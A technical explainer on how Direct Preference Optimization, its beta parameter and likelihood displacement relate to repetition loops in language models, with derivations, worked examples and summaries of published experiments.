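# Direct Preference Optimization with Low-Rank Adaptation, and its effect on repetitive output

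## Preference data, fine-tuning and repetition loops

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or a program has marked one response as better. Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory and computation needed to train a large model by keeping the original weights fixed and training only small matrices that are added to them. Developers often combine the two, and the resulting model may repeat the same word or sentence until it reaches its output limit.

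Three claims link DPO and LoRA to repetition: DPO can cause it, DPO can also fix it if repetitive responses are used as the rejected examples, and LoRA limits the repetition that DPO causes. The claim about LoRA has the least direct evidence.

### How a model produces a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

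$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(u_v/T)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w/T)}$$

Here $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a lower temperature moves probability towards the token that was already most likely.

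The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one every time, which is what "temperature 0" means in practice. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Many systems sample from a shortened list. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach some threshold, such as 0.9.

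The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of many token probabilities is extremely small, so training code adds their logarithms instead. Each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, and repetition loops depend on this feedback.

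### Fine-tuning on examples and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts with example responses and raises the probability of those responses. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the example, summed over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used this loss to teach small models to transcribe scanned pages into a fixed format. They then applied DPO, following the usual order.

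The SFT loss has no term for bad responses, so a bad response loses probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) identified two more gaps in likelihood training. First, it fits the entire distribution with little emphasis on which token ranks highest, though greedy decoding uses only that token. Second, it trains next-token prediction on human-written text and never on the model's own output, so small errors can accumulate when the model continues from text it generated. A model can therefore achieve a low loss and still produce repetition loops.

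A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, a chosen one $y_w$ ($w$ for "win") and a rejected one $y_l$ ($l$ for "lose"). The label only ranks the two responses, so the chosen one may be mediocre and the rejected one may be nearly as good. Annotators, another model or an automatic check can supply the labels.

Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first trained a separate network, called a reward model, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The language model then wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that trains against it for long enough tends to produce odd text that scores well. Developers therefore subtracted a penalty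 from the score for moving away from the starting model. DPO pursues the same objective directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model.

That penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training, $\pi$, and a frozen copy from before, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

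KL divergence is the average, over the responses the trained model now writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is than it was under the reference model. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. If there are only two possible responses and training moves their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, the divergence is about 0.37. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Because the average is over the trained model's own output, a loop that this model now writes often, and the reference model almost never wrote, raises the divergence a lot. A response that the trained model has almost stopped writing has little effect, however far its probability fell.

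### Why a loop keeps going

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens each, and counted an output as repetitive if it ended in a phrase that occurred at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of outputs were repetitive, compared with 0.22% when sampling from the full distribution and 0.28% for human text. Both decoding methods used the same weights, so the difference between them came from how the software picked tokens.

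They also found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repeat, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect more closely by pasting a sentence into the context up to 100 times and recording the probability of each token in every copy. More than 90% of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The probabilities then rose almost steadily until they levelled off. Sentences that were more likely at the start rose faster and ended higher, which is a problem for greedy decoding because it tends to produce likely sentences.

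The cause of this copying is less settled. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) distinguishes explanations based on repetition in the training text from those based on copying circuits in the trained network. The main such circuits are "induction heads", attention components that find what followed the current token earlier in the text and raise its probability. The two explanations are compatible, since the training text affects which circuits form. Welleck and colleagues instead attributed repetition to the likelihood objective. When they added a loss term that lowers the probability of repeated tokens, the share of repeated four-token sequences under greedy decoding fell from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. This is good evidence that training can remove most of the repetition, but weaker evidence about what caused it,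 because a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, observe that the context inside a loop is fully determined, so the chance of another copy is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the looping sentence has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9 at temperature 1, and there is one rival token at every step. The chance of another full copy is then $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. At temperature 0.5, each token's probability rises to about 0.988, and the chance of another copy rises to about 78%. This calculation leaves out the further increase in the probabilities that each copy causes.

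Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop once the looping token is the most probable one at every position. Top-p sampling can also get stuck. With a threshold of 0.9, a looping token that reaches probability 0.9 is the only candidate kept, so the chance of leaving the loop at that position is zero. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before the top-p cutoff, a probability of 0.823 is enough to have the same effect. Sampling from the full distribution at any temperature above zero always keeps some chance of leaving, though it may be too small to matter before the length limit. Chen and Wang tested eleven open models on text repeated up to 200 times. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated units had no chance of ending the loop during the last ten copies, while under full sampling none were in that state.

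### Looping in reasoning models

Loops became rarer as instruction-tuned models improved, but they returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of one model family looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher, and Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

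Pipis and colleagues built a toy task to show how imperfect learning could cause repetition loops. A small model learns to walk through a graph with a fork of five branches. In its training data, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The model never learns which branch is right, so at the fork it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each branch 0.14. Jumping back is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely step, so the model jumps back every time it reaches the fork. Raising the temperature ends most of the looping, but the model still doesn't know which branch is right. In a version whose training walks also explored wrong branches, its walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. These are corrected figures; the team retrained the toy models after an outsider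 found a padding error. How closely real reasoning resembles the fork is an open question, as the team acknowledges.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied what happens inside the model around the start of a loop. They wrote 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and logic puzzles, and separated loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Loops of digits occurred in every type of model. Loops of statements occurred mostly in reasoning models. They appeared in 44.86% of outputs from one distilled 7-billion-parameter model, but in less than 3% of outputs from each instruction-tuned model they compared.

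When a loop began, the uncertainty in the next-token distribution dropped abruptly to nearly zero, and attention concentrated on the most recent tokens, which were by then repeats. In statement loops, the ideas began to repeat before the exact wording did. A classifier that used the model's internal activations flagged 64% to 76% of these loops before the first verbatim repeat, often by 40 sentences or more, but it also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal outputs.

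Duan and colleagues also report that loops of digits persist at temperature 1.0, which they interpret as evidence of a strong built-in bias. Such a bias may be part of the cause, but they also used a top-p threshold of 0.9 at that temperature. By Chen and Wang's criterion, such a threshold can by itself prevent the model from leaving a loop, so the result does not isolate the effect of temperature.

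Newer models still get stuck in repetition loops. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations at a temperature of 0.7.

### Three things called repetition

Everything so far concerns verbatim loops within one output. People also use "repetition" for phrases that a model overuses across many outputs, and for a narrow vocabulary. A training method can improve one of these while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

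For verbatim loops, a common measure is the share of repeated n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) in an output. Welleck and colleagues define it as

$$\text{seq-rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of unique } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Measuring n-gram repetition works best alongside a check for whether the output reached the length limit. A model stuck in a loop usually fails to produce the token that ends a response, whereas an output containing a table or a long calculation can repeat many n-grams and then stop normally.

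The measured rate of looping depends heavily on the threshold for counting something as a loop. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed theirs from a 30-token sequence appearing 20 times to a 10-token sequence appearing 10 times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the model needed more than once. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post from July 2026, uses a different threshold, requiring a section to repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters. Loop rates from different papers are therefore not comparable.

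Exact matching also misses near-loops. In one of the constellation lists that Lazaridis and colleagues collected, entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans", each with a new number in front. Their detector strips the numbering and looks for four identical lines in a row.

Overused phrases need a different yardstick, because each output may read perfectly well by itself. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, divide a phrase's frequency in model output by its frequency in human text:

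$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by the model Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text. A loop detector would not catch this repetition, because many stories share the same heroine but each can mention her a normal number of times.

Low lexical diversity is broader still. The model uses too few words and word combinations, whether or not any particular phrase stands out. The usual measure is distinct-$n$, the number of unique n-grams divided by the total number of tokens. On a single output this is nearly one minus seq-rep-$n$, so distinct-$n$ adds information only when computed over many outputs together. For example, a model that answers every prompt with the same paragraph, itself free of repeated n-grams, has very low diversity across outputs. Distinct-$n$ also falls as text gets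 longer, because common words recur. Paech and colleagues therefore control for length and average distinct-$n$ with several other vocabulary measures.

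## The DPO loss and what beta does in it

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Computing the loss requires only preference pairs and the probabilities that two language models assign to them.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with an assumption about how people choose between two responses. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

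$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly if a person perceives each reward with random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) and picks whichever response then looks better.

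Next comes the objective, with the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Beta is the price of KL divergence in units of reward. Both terms are averages over responses that the model writes, so they fit under a single average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

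This looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes that, at the cost of an extra term $-\log Z(x)$ that doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are identical, so the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

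Suppose there are only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The best model gives the better response a probability of 73% when beta is 1, 88% when beta is 0.5, and more than 99.99% when beta is 0.1. At this exact optimum, then, a smaller beta means a model further from the reference. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on another family of generative models, adds that the output becomes less diverse.

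Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z(x)\right)$$

The troublesome $Z(x)$ is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The logarithm that is left is the response's log-ratio, which measures how far its probability has risen or fallen from the reference model's. The chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's is the margin:

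$$\Delta = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability of the observed label is now $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. DPO adjusts the model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising their average negative log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})\big]$$

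Rafailov and colleagues also proved that any reward function has an equivalent of the form "beta times a log-ratio", provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

The loss uses four log-probabilities per pair, two from the model in training and two from the reference model. The model generates no text during training. Because the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities in advance and save the memory it would occupy. Lambert recommends this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

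The loss depends only on improvement over the reference model. Cho points out in *Continued musing on DPO* that a model can therefore improve on a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly and still rank it wrongly. For example, if the reference model gave the rejected response $e^5$ times the probability of the chosen one, a margin of 3 still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely. Training starts from the reference model, where every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, so Cho is mistaken in suggesting that the loss starts close to zero and leaves little to learn at first.

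### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the optimiser moves the model's weights, after a change of sign:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{push up}} - \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{push down}}\Big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss pushes up the probability of the chosen response, just as SFT would, and pushes down the probability of the rejected response, which is SFT in reverse. Both pushes act on the same weights, and the two responses usually share many words, so the chosen response can end up less probable than before. This is called likelihood displacement.

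The weight is one half when training starts and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute little. If the model moves the wrong way on a pair, the margin turns negative and the weight rises towards one. The gradient in the original paper's main text is correct, but the derivation in its appendix reverses the sign inside the sigmoid, which would make the weight grow with the margin.

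Rafailov and colleagues tried training without the weight. Their variant, called "unlikelihood", raises $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ by the same rule on every pair, however far apart the two log-probabilities already are. They printed two summaries of Reddit posts sampled from the model at temperature 1.0. One begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" to the end, except for a stray "UB". The other gets as far as "when an old woman was tripping the" before it also repeats "when". They kept the variant for a simpler task on film reviews, but dropped it from their summary and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless.

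Their explanation is that nothing limits how far the training lowers the rejected response. A log-probability has no floor, so each further halving of the rejected response's probability improves the loss by the same amount as the one before, even when the response is already all but impossible. (The loss term that Welleck and colleagues used against repetition is also called unlikelihood, but it is $-\log(1-p)$ for a token of probability $p$, and it flattens out as $p$ approaches zero.)

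Sampling at temperature 1.0 usually avoids repetition loops, which makes these samples striking. GPT-2 Large almost never looped when Holtzman and colleagues sampled from its full distribution, so the cause here is probably the training rather than the sampling. But there are only two samples, and the paper reports no loop rate. Removing the weight also removes the reference model, whose probabilities are constants and affect the DPO gradient only through the weight. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the text degenerated because the updates were never scaled down or because nothing kept the model close to the reference model.

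### The original experiments

The paper's main results come from three tasks, using models that are small by current standards. GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) learned to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-J (6 billion) summarised Reddit posts, and Pythia-2.8B answered questions from a set of 170,000 dialogues released by Anthropic. Beta was 0.5 for the summaries and 0.1 for the other two tasks.

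In the film review task, a sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure how much reward each method got at a given KL. In a sweep of 22 runs over several methods, DPO got more reward at every level of KL than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. For the summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's version above a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best temperature. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far more computation to run.

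When Rafailov and colleagues evaluated summaries by simply asking GPT-4 which was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive ones than people did, so they switched to a prompt that also asked for concision. If a model with this bias labels preference pairs, it could mark the more repetitive response as chosen.

DPO spread quickly because it was cheap and simple to run. Lambert says the trend started with Zephyr-β in October 2023 and continued with Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and others.

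### A worked example

Suppose that after some training a pair's chosen response has a log-ratio of −2 and its rejected response has a log-ratio of −12. The margin is $-2 - (-12) = 10$. With a beta of 0.1, the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to $\log(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.313$.

Suppose the log-ratio is −2 for the chosen response and −12 for the rejected one. The loss has fallen because the margin between them has grown from 0 to 10. But the chosen response now has only $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its original probability. The margin grew only because the rejected response's probability fell much further, to about one part in 163,000 of its original value. Log-ratios of +5 and −5 would give exactly the same loss, so the loss curve doesn't show whether the model has become more likely to write the chosen response or less likely to write either.

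The table adds the same calculation for a beta of 0.5. The last column gives the size of the gradient with respect to the margin, which is beta times the weight.

| Beta | Margin | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | Beta × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |

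At the start of training, when the margin is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is five times as large with a beta of 0.5 as with a beta of 0.1. The two gradients are equal at a margin of about 5. At a margin of 10, the gradient with a beta of 0.5 is one-eighth as large as with 0.1.

*$\xi$-DPO* (2026) describes the same crossover in SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, where a larger beta gives larger gradients on pairs with a small gap and almost no gradient on pairs with a large gap.

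### What beta means

Software guides tend to describe beta as setting how strongly the preferences affect training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training library, says beta controls "the strength of the preference signal". Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of that company's training service, also uses the phrase "preference strength", but adds that higher values are more conservative. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger beta as more pressure to follow the preferences. A newcomer who reads all three will not know whether to raise or lower beta to make a model follow the preferences more closely.

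Each description is right about part of the training. A larger beta makes the gradient larger at first, as the table shows. It is also more conservative, because the gradient shrinks sooner and the exact optimum is closer to the reference model. "Strength" describes only the larger initial gradient, and a developer who raises beta to make the model follow the preferences more closely may get the opposite.

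Beta sets the margin at which the loss flattens. The weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.27 at $1/\beta$, and below 0.01 at about $4.6/\beta$. For $\beta = 0.1$ those last two margins are 10 and 46, and for $\beta = 0.5$ they are 2 and about 9.

If three in four annotators prefer the first of two responses and the dataset contains both labels in that proportion, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.75$. This requires a margin $\Delta$ of about 11 with a beta of 0.1, or about 2.2 with a beta of 0.5. A smaller beta therefore means the model must change more to fit the same preferences.

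Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what the two effects do together when training stops before it reaches an optimum. Suppose updates on a pair become negligible once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some small number $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau$$

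With $\tau = 0.01$, for example, training stops at a margin of about 8 when beta is 0.5 and about 22 when beta is 0.1. The margin peaks at about 28 for a beta near 0.046 and falls as beta decreases further. At 0.02 or less, the model stays at the reference because even the initial gradient, $\beta/2$, is no larger than $\tau$. So lowering beta moves the model further from the reference only up to a point. The threshold is a simplification that combines the effects of noise, the learning rate schedule and the length of the run, but Kruzhilov's measured KL also peaks at an intermediate beta.

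Dividing the DPO loss by beta keeps the same optimum but removes beta's direct effect on the size of the gradient, so beta affects only where the loss flattens. Kruzhilov proposes training on this version. As beta approaches zero, the weight on each pair's gradient approaches one half, whatever the margin. Every pair then gets a constant push in the same direction as in the "unlikelihood" variant with equal weight on both responses. Kruzhilov found training at this limit less stable than at any positive beta, but the paper doesn't report whether the output looped. In ordinary DPO with a tiny beta, the push doesn't fade either, but beta scales it down to almost nothing, so the danger appears mainly if a developer raises the learning rate to compensate.

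Beta and the margin enter the loss only as a product, so loss values from runs with different betas are not comparable. In the table, a margin of 10 gives a loss of 0.313 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.0067 at a beta of 0.5. Training logs also often omit the margin itself. Hugging Face's trainer multiplies the margin by beta before recording it as the reward margin, so a logged value of 1 means a margin of 10 at a beta of 0.1, but only 2 at a beta of 0.5.

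Even at the exact optimum, beta reflects both the weight of the KL penalty and the amount of noise in people's judgements. The derivation doesn't show this because the Bradley–Terry formula fixes the noise at one unit. Kruzhilov shows that if the noise has some other scale, the beta in the loss is the KL penalty weight divided by that scale. A given beta could therefore reflect a high penalty weight and noisy annotators, or a low weight and consistent ones, and the preference data isn't enough to tell which.

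### Why the KL penalty does not guarantee a low KL

In a finite DPO run on a fixed set of pairs, beta is a poor predictor of the KL distance, even though the derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty. Lambert writes that beta sets this distance explicitly, because DPO steps towards the exact solution. That is true of the ideal model in the closed-form formula, for a given reward.

The loss itself contains no KL term. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, looked for what takes its place by expanding the loss around a margin of zero:

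$$\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}) \approx 0.693 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}$$

The middle term favours a larger margin. The last term penalises a large margin in either direction, which is what keeps the model near the reference. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of a real KL penalty also comes from a squared term, but one averaged over responses that the model currently writes, whereas DPO averages over the responses in the dataset. The two penalties can differ whenever the model starts to write things that the dataset doesn't contain.

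*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an extreme case with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and never writes the third. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. If the trained model gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$. A model that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimises the loss. The KL-penalised objective would rule this model out, because the model's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

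Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, but the problem remains. If the reference model gave the third response a chance of one in a million, the KL would be about 12 instead of infinite, and the loss would be just as low. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one response that was absent from the pairs, from 0.11 to 0.23. The third response could be a repetition loop, since most preference datasets contain few of those. DPO does not specifically train the model to produce such a response, but any probability lost by the two responses in a pair must go to other responses, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the pair's combined probability declined steadily during training.

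According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), the usual argument that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty requires the model's implied reward to be correct for every possible response. Training can at best make it accurate on responses like those in the data. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also finds that the equivalence depends on an unstated assumption, and warns that the loss curve looks normal when the assumption fails.

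The labels cause a separate problem because most datasets label each pair only once, so there is no disagreement to produce a finite best margin. The loss $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$ keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches its minimum, whatever the value of beta. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that always rank in the same order. DPO keeps raising the probability of the top one, even though the reference model gives all three the same probability. A larger beta slows this drift at large margins but doesn't stop it.

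The model starts as a copy of the reference. Tang and colleagues found that while the model was still close to the reference, the squared term on the dataset and the true KL rose and fell together. The link weakened when beta was small and the model moved away quickly. In practice, the KL stays low largely because the run is short and its steps are small, and a developer has to sample from the trained model to measure the KL.

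## How DPO can make a model repeat itself

During DPO, the chosen responses can become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to text that appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected responses. If that text is repetitive, DPO makes the model repeat itself even though no preference pair favoured repetition.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

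Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long responses or interference between many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt asked whether the model would say a particular statement. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO with a beta of 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the average of the largest fall in each run.

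| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Much of the lost probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, which is harmless. Some went to words with the opposite meaning, sometimes only briefly. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability after five steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the main gainers, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90.

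### Why similar responses make it worse

At each position, a language model computes a vector called the hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden state. Razin and colleagues proved that if the hidden state stayed fixed, DPO on a single pair of one-token responses could never lower the chosen token's probability. But training also moves the hidden state, in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This movement also raises the logit of any other token whose output vector points the same way.

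Suppose DPO is training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and one coordinate of the output vectors measures how negative a word is, with "No" at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is −1, so training lowers the hidden state's value on this coordinate. Each unit of decrease lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both. The more the chosen and rejected responses have in common, the more of the chosen response's direction cancels out when the rejected one is subtracted.

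In longer responses, the hidden states themselves also matter. An update made at one position carries over to another to the extent that their hidden states point the same way. If the rejected response produces similar hidden states to the chosen one, pushing it down therefore pushes the chosen one down as well. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

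$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_{k'} h^{l}_{k'} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^{w}_{k}$ and $h^{l}_{k'}$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected responses. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

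In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one. Nearly all hidden states in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected response adds more of them to the score's first term and raises it. A pair that rejects a long repetition loop in favour of a short clean answer would therefore tend to score high, unless the score is adjusted for length.

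Their main experiment used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. They took 435 such requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each request from each model, and marked refusals as better. The models already refused most of the requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals and a reward model picked the chosen one. After one epoch (a single pass through the training pairs), the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

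Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead. This is strong evidence that pairs of similar responses can cause serious displacement. Razin and colleagues didn't measure repetition, so the result isn't evidence about it. They also note that for long responses it is hard to say in general what kind of text becomes more likely.

### The squeezing effect

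Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a more specific answer: much of the probability goes to whatever the model already found most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the gradient of the softmax. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, $u_i$ its logit, and $l$ the token that training pushes down. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_l}{\partial u_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_l & \text{if } i = l \\ -p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

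A step that lowers $\log p_l$ reduces the rejected token's logit by $1 - p_l$ times the step size and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The logit of the most likely of the other tokens therefore rises the most.

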